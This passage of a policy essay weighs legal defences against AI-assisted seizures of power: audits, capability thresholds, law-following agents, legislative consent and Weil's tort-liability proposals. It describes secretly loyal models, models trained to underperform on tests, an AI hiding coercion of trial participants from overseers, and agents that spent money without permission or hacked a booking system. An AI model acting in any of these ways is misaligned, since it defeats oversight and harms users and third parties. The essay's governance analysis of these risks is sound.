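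A breach might show up as a gap in the log, or as a copy of the model on computers that the company never registered. The regulator could suspend the offender's access immediately and decide the fine later. Such controls would make it harder for one executive to gain exclusive access. They would also make it harder to plant a secret loyalty, because that involves changing how the model behaves.

How much a second signature helps depends on who gives it. If each of two approvers has a 20% chance of reporting an improper request, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 36%. That would be enough to deter the plotter in the example, if officials act on the report. If both approvers owe their jobs to the chief executive and would make the same choice, the chance is still 20%. Lawmakers might therefore want at least one approver to answer to someone outside the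 company.

A rule that binds executives also has to specify whose authorisation counts. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, lists unauthorised access to or modification of a model's weights among critical safety incidents. (Weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model responds.) A chief executive who had planted a secret loyalty in a model could say that he authorised the change himself.

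### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold only determines when other duties begin. The timing matters because, as Davidson and colleagues argue, safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully assist a coup. Developers would have to test their models, including unfinished ones, and notify a regulator when one reached a set level of skill in an area such as hacking or AI research.

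A developer could breach this duty by skipping the tests, training a model to do badly on them, or concealing a training run. The regulator could look for these breaches by running its own tests and checking the company's purchases of chips and electricity. This would help most against exclusive access, because officials would learn that one project was pulling ahead while its lead was still small enough to address.

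Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is a convenient stand-in for the model's abilities because a company can estimate it before training begins. The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those a developer uses for later modifications. Officials would have to review the threshold at least every two years, taking advances in efficiency into account, but they could only raise it. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with less compute, they couldn't lower the threshold to cover it.

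Another approach is to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three US bills and judge the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from early December, the strongest. The Act would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to set and keep to limits on capability growth. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. In effect, it could ban fully automated AI research.

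The draft addresses AI that improves itself too quickly for people to control, but the same power would also make it harder to plant a secret loyalty in an AI system. If the law kept people involved in AI research, a chief executive could no longer do this using AI workers alone, and would have to deceive or recruit those people.

### Distribution of control

Rules on the distribution of control mainly bind governments. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. They also want AI developers to share advanced capabilities with multiple independent groups. For example, if the legislature had AI as good as the president's, the president would no longer have exclusive access to those capabilities.

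Some breaches would be fairly easy to see. If a ministry buys all its drones from one company, there is a contract that shows this, and a military AI system that takes orders from one office must be configured to do so. The legislature could refuse to fund the purchase, and public auditors or courts could challenge it. It would be harder to find an unofficial channel through which one person could command systems that different officers appear to control.

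Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of having a secret loyalty in its systems, independently of the others. If one supplier equips the whole force, there is a 10% chance that all of it is compromised. Splitting the supply among three reduces that chance to 0.1%, but raises the chance that at least part of the force is compromised from 10% to 27%.

Whether dividing the army's AI systems among several suppliers makes a country safer depends on how much force a plotter needs, and 60 soldiers were enough to seize power in Dahomey. If a third of the systems could take the capital while the rest stood by, three suppliers would be worse than one. So the rule must also require that the other systems have commanders who are able and willing to resist.

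A government might also combine all frontier AI development into one national project, perhaps for security. Davidson and colleagues advise against such a project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and they want any plan for one to include safeguards against coups. Competition between companies makes exclusive access less likely without anyone having to enforce a ban on it.

### Audit rights

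Audit rights allow outsiders to inspect a model, its training data, its logs and its safeguards, even if the company objects. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) described a much weaker arrangement, in which safety claims rested entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outside assessors they had chosen. The same month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in urging the US Senate to make independent audits compulsory and calling for more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally.

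Obstruction is the most useful breach for a regulator, because a company that turns inspectors away or destroys a log has broken the law whatever the log contained. A judge can order the company to comply and punish it for contempt of court if it refuses.

Audits are the main defence against secret loyalties. Checking the training data exposed planted loyalties much more reliably than questioning the model did, so a right to question the finished model would be much less useful than a right to see how the company made it. Davidson and colleagues also want auditors to examine the training code.

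Auditors also need to be independent of the people they inspect. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to commission an audit every year, and would bar an auditor if either side had a financial interest in the other. But the developer could still choose and pay the auditor. The audit would also cover only whether the developer had followed its own published safety framework, so a developer whose framework never mentioned secret loyalties could pass.

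Licensed verification organisations would provide a second check on companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, assessing whether their frameworks, governance and safeguards were adequate. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises this arrangement for using the industry's specialists while leaving the Commerce Department to license the verifiers and to intervene only when a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

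The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that because there are about five frontier labs, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones. It adds that a requirement to test models before release is only as effective as the agency's staff and tools allow.

But government inspectors who are independent of a company still work under the president. If a Commerce Department inspector discovers that a model favours the president, they report it to someone the president appointed. This is a reason to give the same rights to a second inspector who answers to the legislature. Davidson and colleagues likewise want technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature.

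### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Law-following AI builds the restraint into the system itself. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents in high-stakes roles, such as government work, should be loyal to the people they serve, but only within the law. They call an agent that also obeys unlawful orders an "AI henchman".

One precondition rule would be a design duty. Before an agency deployed an AI agent, the supplier would have to show that the agent refuses clearly unlawful orders, such as an order to keep an elected legislature from meeting. Testers could vary which official gives the order and what excuse accompanies it. The supplier would breach the duty by selling an agent that failed the tests, and the agency would breach it by deploying an untested one. A court could halt the deployment in either case.

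The duty addresses the risk of an AI workforce loyal to one leader. It restores the chance that subordinates will refuse, even when the leader is certain of escaping punishment.

A system with a secret loyalty might refuse every order in the tests and later obey whoever it is loyal to, so the duty has to be paired with audits of how the developer trained the system. The design would also have to specify which law the agent should follow. Fujimori issued decrees to remove the judges, and an agent that treated any decree as law would have helped him. The design would need to identify the constitutional rules that a leader can't change by decree, and the agent would have to refuse orders that break those rules while they are still in force.

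### Consent from the legislature

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a LawAI proposal, addresses the earlier decision of whether the executive may hand a major government function to AI at all. "Advice and consent" is the US Constitution's phrase for the Senate's role in approving judges and senior officials. If the executive needs approval to appoint a powerful official, it should arguably also need approval to replace thousands of officials with software.

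This duty binds the head of government, whom company regulation reaches least. The legislature could attach conditions to its consent, such as a test of whether the system obeys unlawful orders or a limit on who can change the system's instructions. Lawmakers could refuse to fund an unapproved deployment, and a court could order the government to stop it.

It also does well by the standard of the detection example. An executive might hide a change to one model, but it would be hard to replace most of a ministry or an army without anyone noticing, because the change would show up in budgets, contracts and redundancies. Detection would be close to certain for the largest deployments. It is less certain that anyone would act, but while the deployment is still only a proposal, the officials and soldiers it would replace are at their posts and can refuse to carry it out.

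Requiring the legislature's consent is less useful when the leader's party controls the legislature and approves whatever the leader asks. It also fails if the executive gradually expands a small approved system until it runs the whole department. A statute could address gradual expansion by requiring fresh consent whenever a system takes over more staff or new powers.

### What the law covers in December 2026

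Frontier AI laws have become similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to do so, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act imposes broader duties on the developers of the most capable models, who can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The table compares both laws with the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

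| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | The same | Large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Outside inspection | No compulsory audit | Yearly audit, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Commission can evaluate models; code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
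| Internal use | Developers assess the risk and report to the state | Developers' frameworks must cover it | Unclear for models used only internally |
| Government use | Lawful federal activity excluded | Lawful federal activity excluded | Military, defence and national security uses excluded |

None of the three texts lists a seizure of power among the harms it defines, and the American definitions would exclude many such seizures. Fujimori closed Congress and purged the courts without killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property in one incident. An AI-enabled self-coup like his could be just as bloodless.

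Beyond casualties and damage, a qualifying incident under the FRONTIER Act must involve a model helping to develop a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, with no meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. In an AI-enabled seizure of power, a person directs the AI, so the parts about models acting on their own would mostly not apply. A plot that used a model to build weapons could still come under the bill.

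The exclusion of lawful federal activity is a further gap, because it might cover a president's purchase of obedient military robots.

New York's RAISE Act, amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the act also counts deaths, injuries and property damage from a single incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a confidential draft bill that Anthropic pitched to Congress would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on a similar scale, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls. A model that perfectly obeyed its developer's chief executive would not count as having escaped those controls.

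European law comes closer. The AI Act's preamble includes harm to democratic processes among the risks of the most capable models, and the code of practice gives concentration of power as an example of a risk for developers to consider. The code also calls for protection against insiders and lists a model's disregard for legal duties as a possible source of danger. But the four risks that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer has to examine seizures of power only if it identifies them as a serious risk, even though its own chief executive might be the one plotting a seizure.

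The three newest American bills would add stronger tools for much the same purpose. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. They mention no provision about seizures of power in their comparison. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

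Approval at release doesn't cover an executive who wants exclusive access and so uses the model inside the company without releasing it. The SAFE AI Act handles this case better because its evaluators would also test models before internal deployment. Its liability rule fits less well, since it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and a model that carried out its chief executive's plot would be doing what he intended.

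Licensing also gives the executive branch more control over who can use advanced AI. An export-control order cut off access to a model in June 2026, and *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls this de facto licensing. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's approach. A statute can at least set conditions on that power and let a court review how officials use it.

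State laws provide an enforcer whom the president doesn't appoint. California's attorney general can sue under SB 53 regardless of what the Commerce Department decides. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have put a three-year block on state laws aimed at AI development. It could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, and the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as a floor that states can build on.

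The rules for military AI are separate. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that the 2026 defence authorisation act included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. Limits on who commands military AI, or on how much of it one company supplies, would fit better in such an act than in a law about AI developers.

Lawmakers could close much of the remaining gap with modest changes. They could add helping an unlawful seizure of power to the list of harms, without requiring a minimum number of deaths, and state that a chief executive's approval doesn't authorise a hidden change to a model. Extending the duties to government use would be harder, because the government would have to agree to restrain itself. Any such rules would also need time to take effect. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would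 begin only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

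## The argument that liability can still deter, before success

Anyone who wants to seize power has to prepare for it, and until they succeed, the courts still work. Defenders of liability argue that it can deter people during this period, when prosecutors can charge plotters with conspiracy or attempt. Companies that supply dangerous AI will probably cause some smaller harms before they contribute to a catastrophe, and the victims of those harms can sue.

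### Punishing the attempt

Shavell (1990), in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, explained why it makes sense to punish people who try to do harm and fail. Suppose half of all bank robberies fail, and the police catch 30% of robbers whether or not they got the money. If courts could punish only successful robbers, someone planning a robbery would have a 15% chance of going to prison. Punishing failed attempts too doubles that to 30%, and it costs little because the police are chasing robbers anyway.

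Lawmakers could get the same effect by doubling the sentence for robberies that succeed, but only if the doubled sentence does not exceed the highest penalty they can impose. *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives this upper limit as one reason to punish attempts. A successful seizure of power is an extreme case, because the highest penalty that anyone can impose afterwards may be close to zero. Attempt liability therefore supplies nearly all the deterrence against a seizure, whereas for robbery it adds to the punishment for the completed crime.

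That might still be enough to deter. A one-in-three chance of discovery, followed by the full penalty, deters even a plotter who is certain to win once the preparations are complete. The calculation is the same whether a regulator or a detective discovers the plot, and the detective's case can end in a long prison sentence instead of a fine.

Shavell points out that attempts are easier to catch when the crime takes a long time to prepare or often fails. Coups have usually needed both time and accomplices. If each accomplice has an independent 5% chance of exposing the plot, the chance of discovery is 34% with eight accomplices but only 14% with three. Advanced AI could reduce the number of accomplices even more. Conspiracy requires an agreement between people, so an executive who plotted only with AI systems might not be guilty of it. Prosecutors would then have to charge an attempt, which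 usually means waiting until the plot is further along.

How early liability can apply depends on the evidence. Someone who has put a lethal dose of poison in a victim's drink has plainly attempted murder. If the police instead arrest that person leaving the drugstore with the poison, Shavell thinks it may be reasonable to impose no penalty, because nobody can be sure what would have happened next. An executive who has secretly copied a model without its safeguards is at a similarly early stage, so the same uncertainty applies.

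Attempt liability and precondition rules can work together. If the only penalty for the unauthorised copy is a fine worth 5 to the plotter, regulators have to catch about 95% of plots to deter someone with a 99% chance of success. Suppose instead that in half the cases where regulators find such a copy, prosecutors also prove a plot and obtain the full penalty of 200. The average penalty for being caught then rises to just over 100, so regulators need to catch slightly less than half of plots.

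Punishing abandoned attempts can also keep plotters who lose their nerve from giving up. Suppose a plotter is partway through and now puts the chance of success at 55%. With a prize of 100, a penalty of 200 and an 80% chance of punishment after failure, carrying on has an expected value of −17. If plotters who give up go free, this one gives up. But if they face the same penalty with a 20% chance of discovery, giving up has an expected value of −40, so the plotter carries on. Shavell notes that the law can avoid this by treating abandoned attempts leniently and punishing interrupted ones in full, provided that courts can tell the two apart.

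Prison also keeps a failed plotter from trying again. That is useful even against idealists and gamblers whom no threat would have deterred.

### Weil's proposal for AI developers

Most AI developers don't want to seize power, but they may still be careless, and other people bear most of the resulting risk. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to make developers bear that risk themselves by changing tort law, the law under which injured people sue for damages. He writes mainly about AI that behaves in ways its developer didn't intend, but his proposal also covers misuse, such as terrorists using AI to build a biological weapon.

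Under existing American law, a victim usually has to prove negligence. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to interpret negligence narrowly. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether an AI company had used standard safety techniques, not whether it should have released the model at all. A company could use every standard technique and still release a dangerous model, because nobody yet knows how to make the most capable systems reliably safe.

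Weil would therefore replace negligence with strict liability. Courts already apply this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers, however careful they are, and could extend it to advanced AI by classifying its development as an abnormally dangerous activity.

Strict liability still leaves uninsurable risk, the risk of harm too large for any court to collect compensation for in practice. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. He also counts harm as uninsurable if it leaves the legal system unable to function, as a successful seizure of power often would.

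His solution is to charge the company for the larger risk when a smaller harm (a near miss, or warning shot) reveals it. The victims would receive ordinary compensation plus punitive damages, an extra award based on how much worse the harm could have been.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial, tricks and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from the people overseeing it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so the expected harm was $2 billion. Each participant receives $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages.

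This award is the right size only if every such deployment leads to a near miss. If only one in ten did, the company would expect to pay $200 million for creating $2 billion of expected harm, so the award would have to be $20 billion. The right award therefore depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. Weil similarly argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but if there are only ten, they probably can't motivate developers to reduce the most extreme risks.

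For the supplier with $10 billion in assets, delaying its product would cost $500 million and halve the 1% chance of a successful seizure, which would cause $1 trillion in harm. Ordinary liability gave it only a $40 million incentive to delay. Damages for near misses could change its decision. Suppose the same weakness in its vetting leads to 1,000 near misses for every successful seizure, and courts award $1 billion in punitive damages for each near miss. The supplier then expects ten near misses if it releases the product now and five if it delays. Delaying would save it up to $5 billion in damages, enough to justify the $500 million cost of delay.

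With ten near misses per seizure, each award should be $100 billion, but the firm can pay only $10 billion. Waiting then saves it about $500 million, which equals the cost of the delay. If near misses are any rarer, the firm releases the product.

### Compulsory insurance

A developer that thinks its model is safe won't worry about punitive damages. Weil would therefore require liability insurance for both training and deployment, with coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. To go ahead, the company would have to persuade an insurer to write a policy it could afford, or its investors to put up enough capital to cover the risk. The insurer is likely to be more cautious than the developer, and the premium would make the company pay for the risk before anyone is hurt.

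This is a precondition rule, though Weil calls it "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. A company without insurance would be breaking the law even if its model never harmed anyone. The premium would also rise with the model's capability, so someone would have to measure it, as they would for a capability threshold.

Compulsory insurance can't provide this deterrence by itself. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that if companies aren't liable for the harm they cause, their insurance premiums stop reflecting the risk. No insurer expects to pay claims after a successful seizure of power, so the risk of one adds nothing directly to the premium. It affects the premium only if the insurer expects near misses and has to cover the punitive damages for them.

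Too few insurers may also be willing to do this. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. If no insurer will cover a model and its developer can't raise the capital, compulsory insurance amounts to a ban. Weil might accept that result for a very dangerous model, but insurers may also refuse to cover a fairly safe one because they have no data for pricing the risk.

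### Why Weil puts liability at the centre

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil wants liability at the centre, with other policies filling the gaps.

The main reason is that developers know more than regulators. An official has to decide in advance which precautions a company must take, whereas a company that expects to pay for all the harm has to find the precautions itself. This argument is strong for suppliers, because a developer's engineers know which safeguards are easiest to remove and its sales staff know which customers keep asking to have them removed, while a rule written two years earlier may not mention either.

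Strict liability also gives companies a reason to go beyond established practice. Under a fixed rule, a company that has met every requirement gains nothing by spending more on safety research or waiting six months for better tools. If it will have to pay for whatever goes wrong, it may gain a lot by doing either.

Weil also argues that legislators who disagree about whether AI is dangerous can agree on liability more easily than on costly rules, because under liability a developer whose models harm nobody pays nothing. He adds that a jury decides after a particular system has failed in a particular way, so it has evidence that a regulator writing rules in advance lacks. He accepts that estimating the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen is very hard, but argues that regulators must make the same estimate, at least implicitly, whenever they decide how strict a rule should be.

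Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price. Governments can tax emissions because they can measure them, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, by contrast, nobody can measure the risk well enough to tax it, but courts can often trace a harm to the system that caused it.

The comparison is less helpful for a seizure of power, because courts might trace the harm and still be unable to hold anyone liable for it. The information a jury gains by waiting is useful only if it comes from an earlier, smaller failure.

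### Objections to near-miss damages

Preventing small harms might do nothing to prevent large ones. A developer could train its model to refuse to help petty fraudsters while still giving its chief executive unmonitored access. The company would face fewer lawsuits and look safer, but the chance of a seizure would be the same. Damages for near misses could even make matters worse by giving the company a strong incentive to conceal incidents that would warn others of the danger.

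Weil's reply, as he told AXRP, is that punitive damages should be larger when the measures that would have prevented the actual harm would also tend to reduce the uninsurable risk. If a swindler gets past a supplier's weak vetting, the supplier should pay heavy damages, because vetting that would have stopped the swindler might also stop a general trying to seize power. Ordinary compensation is enough if a chatbot libels someone, since fixing that problem probably wouldn't affect the risk of a seizure.

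This removes much of the reward for cosmetic fixes, if courts can judge the link correctly. But it can't create a lawsuit where there is no smaller harm, and a secret loyalty to the chief executive may injure nobody until the chief executive uses it.

A company could also keep near misses quiet by settling. Weil's original article discusses paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. Suppose half of a $20 million award goes to the fund. A winning plaintiff would keep $10 million and the company would pay $20 million, so both would do better by settling privately for $15 million. The company would still have a reason to be careful, but regulators and other developers might never hear about the near miss.

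Juries might also get the numbers badly wrong. Weil told AXRP that they don't have to be precise. Companies respond to the liability they expect, so awards only need to track the risk roughly and without systematic bias. But this assumes that a company can always pay. If some awards would exceed its assets, even unbiased errors weaken deterrence. Suppose the right award is $10 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $19 billion. A company with $10 billion in assets would pay either $1 billion or $10 billion, an average of $5.5 billion.

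Punitive damages face considerable legal obstacles. They usually require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation. In the clinical-trial example, the multiple is 200. Weil thinks that state courts have the power to relax these rules and that legislatures could do so too.

He prefers legislation because courts can't announce their policies in advance, as he explains in *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Courts have to wait for a case, and companies may make their most important decisions before the first cases finish. Under a statute, companies could know beforehand what they would owe.

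The objection that Weil (2024) takes most seriously in *The limits of liability* is that there may be no warning shots. He concedes that near-miss damages would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce near misses, but he sees no strong reason to think that this is the usual case. His examples, however, mostly involve AI systems that malfunction, and a malfunctioning system doesn't always choose when it causes harm. People planning a seizure of power would try hard to avoid an early incident that ended up in court.

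### Liability as a brake on AI in 2025 and 2026

Small incidents with AI agents give this debate some real cases. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) says that OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent a user's money without permission, and that the same failure might have allowed much larger losses. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that an Australian asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class.

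The person who lost their place in the class suffered very little harm. To award near-miss damages, a court would have to estimate the chance that an agent willing to do this would have done something catastrophic elsewhere. Almost any estimate would lead to damages far greater than the price of a fitness class.

Weil helped design a narrower bill, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. It would make the developer liable for any act of an AI system that would be a tort if a person did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. In Weil's example, a user asks an agent to start a profitable business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. The developer should pay because the user is innocent.

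The proviso excludes most AI-enabled seizures of power. A general who uses an AI system to take the capital intends what the system does, so the bill would not make the developer strictly liable. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule has the same gap. Victims could still sue the developer for negligence, but they would have to identify the precaution it should have taken.

Some lawyers also criticise strict liability for AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it under current law if they see AI as socially useful, though he thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing. Ramakrishnan also defends negligence law, with qualifications. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could greatly increase what people pay to insure themselves against injury,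 and so leave them worse off even if it made AI safer.

By the autumn of 2026, several senators from both parties were pushing for civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced AI (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) proposes three legal changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

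Some people now use liability as an argument against regulation. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) attributes this view to the investor Joe Lonsdale and replies that aviation needs both. Marcus told a Senate hearing in 2023 that lawsuits can take a decade or more. Weil, who doesn't go as far as Lonsdale, told AXRP that safety rules can be useful as long as they don't displace the right to sue. He and Arnold oppose giving companies immunity in exchange for following light transparency rules.

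### Plotters, suppliers and government users

Near-miss damages do little to deter a plotter, who may cause no smaller harm before the seizure and whose victims can't sue after it succeeds. The plotter could still be prosecuted for the attempt, but that threat deters only to the extent that someone is likely to discover the plot in time and be able to prove it. If the plotter runs an AI company, the company's insurer might demand outside checks on its executives. But the insurer has no financial reason to look for a plot by the chief executive if it expects no claims from one.

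The case for liability is much stronger for a negligent supplier. Liability works best when a model has many customers, because poor vetting will let ordinary criminals use the model long before a general uses it in a coup, and the criminals' victims will sue. A company that builds a military system for one ministry may cause no such earlier harm, even though its system would be far more useful in a coup. Foreign suppliers can also ignore a judgment if they have few assets in the country, and Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that national liability systems are increasingly inadequate for AI harms that cross borders.

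Some harms also give nobody grounds to sue. Weil concedes that election interference and misinformation are unlikely to lead to lawsuits. A slow takeover by an elected leader may consist largely of harms like these, spread across millions of people, so a supplier that helped with it might never be sued.

Liability is weakest against governments. The law shields many of them from lawsuits by default, and Weil notes that even when a government waives its immunity, officials respond more to political incentives than to economic ones. The usual political penalty is losing the next election, which a self-coup can prevent. A government could also promise to pay any damages its AI supplier owed, which would leave the supplier little financial reason to refuse a dangerous contract. Weil accepts that liability would be a weak tool if governments nationalised the leading AI companies, and that even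 without nationalisation it would be poor at constraining officials' use of AI. He thinks ideas like law-following AI will probably be needed there.

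## The arguments against relying on rules about preconditions

Weil accepts that liability does little to restrain governments, which seems to leave precondition rules as the way to restrain them. Some critics conclude that these rules fail for the same reason as later penalties, because a president who can dismiss judges can probably dismiss auditors too. Other critics worry that if the rules work and keep powerful AI away from almost everyone, the few people who still have it may find it easier to seize power.

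### The regress objection

A court deters a plotter only if it will still be independent after the seizure. According to the regress objection, auditors are also vulnerable, because they must keep their jobs while the plot is under way, and anyone able to remove the court could remove them too, and sooner. Constitutions often protect judges' posts, whereas a minister may be able to cancel an access rule with a new regulation, and an auditor's contract may expire next year. The plotter also has more reason to remove the auditor first, since the auditor might discover the plot before it is complete. Lawmakers could forbid the dismissal of auditors, but the leader could repeal that law as well.

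Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, finds the same regress in constitutional law. Lawyers often point to the courts to explain why governments obey constitutions, but that only moves the question to why people with soldiers and money obey judges. Levinson traces this doubt back at least to Hobbes, who argued that a sovereign with the power to repeal laws is not bound by them.

James Madison made the classic statement of this argument while defending the proposed US Constitution. In *The Federalist 48* (1788), he argued that it wasn't enough to mark the limits of each branch of government precisely and trust to "these parchment barriers". His main evidence was the conduct of state legislatures, which he feared more than the executive. In Virginia, the judges and the executive depended on the legislature for their pay. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, warned that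 if the legislature took over their powers, it could pass its decisions as acts, which would bind the other two branches.

Pennsylvania's constitution contained something close to a precondition rule, which required the legislature to print public bills in advance so that people could consider them. A council that reviewed the state's record in 1783 and 1784 found that the legislature had passed many laws without doing so, and had varied judges' salaries, which the constitution required to be fixed. These examples count against proposals such as LawAI's, which rely on the legislature to restrain the president.

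Someone who raises the regress objection can accept the whole argument from missing punishers while denying the further premise that precondition rules would work better on the same people. In the earlier example, a plotter with a 99% chance of success gives up once the chance of discovery exceeds about a third. Suppose auditors would uncover half of all plots, but the plotter has a 40% chance of quietly getting rid of the auditors first. The chance of discovery then falls to 30%, and the plotter goes ahead.

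The objection is weaker for some plotters than others. A plotter who can remove the courts after succeeding may not be able to remove the auditors beforehand. The head of an AI company can't repeal a statute and would have to influence the people who can. This is possible, and *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for lawmakers, cites the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that firms in highly concentrated industries gain enough lobbying power to capture their regulators. But gaining that influence takes time and involves other people. The objection is strongest for a head of government who can already lawfully dismiss the auditors.

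### How a law can help people resist together

If laws can't enforce themselves, the many powerful leaders who obey them must have some other reason to. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) argues that officials respect limits on their power when doing so is in their interests. That depends partly on how citizens will respond to a violation, and citizens have to coordinate their response.

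Suppose a president governs two groups, farmers and factory workers, and tries to take away rights worth 30 to each. If both groups resist, the president backs down, and each group loses 10 from the effort of resisting. If only one group resists, the president wins, and that group loses its rights and suffers another 40 in reprisals.

| Outcome for one group | The other group resists | The other group submits |
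|---|---|---|
| It resists | −10 | −70 |
| It submits | −30 | −30 |

Both groups are better off if they resist together, but neither wants to resist alone. With these numbers, a group should resist only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to join in.

The groups may also disagree about what counts as an abuse of power. Suppose the farmers think the president has gone too far but see only a 50% chance that the workers agree. The farmers submit, and if the workers reason the same way, the president wins even though both groups object.

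Now suppose a well-known law forbids exactly what the president has done. Each group can see that the president has broken it, and knows that the other can too. If each now thinks the other is 80% likely to resist, both resist. A president who foresees this will leave their rights alone, even if no court could enforce the law.

Hadfield and Weingast, in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), describe a model of this kind with two buyers and a seller, and suggest that it could also represent citizens and a sovereign. Each buyer has a private view of which actions by the seller count as a breach of contract. It takes a boycott by both buyers to deter the seller. The buyers can coordinate if a public institution classifies the seller's actions and everyone knows that everyone else relies on its classifications. The model has no police force, and Hadfield and Weingast give ancient Athens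 as an example of a society with considerable legal order but no specialised enforcement agency.

Each buyer must also think that taking part is worthwhile, because the institution's classifications won't always match the buyer's views. Sometimes a buyer has to join a boycott to punish a wrong done to the other buyer. The same problem arises if the president attacks only the farmers. The workers lose 10 by helping them, and doing so protects none of the workers' own rights at the time. Suppose the farmers would help the workers later only if the workers help them now. With the farmers' help, the workers would lose 10 instead of 30 if the president attacked their rights. The workers should therefore help now if they think the president is more than 50% likely to attack them next. This means a president can divide the groups by convincing the workers that they are safe.

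Madison similarly wrote to Jefferson in October 1788, in a letter reproduced by Teaching American History, that a charter of rights could be "a signal for rousing and uniting the superior force of the community". But he was writing about monarchies, where the people together are stronger than the king. In a republic, he thought, the majority already held political and physical power, so a charter would do less to stop abuses that the majority supported. A signal to resist would likewise do little to stop a self-coup that most people want. And if a president commanded an army of obedient machines, the majority might no longer have superior force.

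### Removing an auditor as a signal

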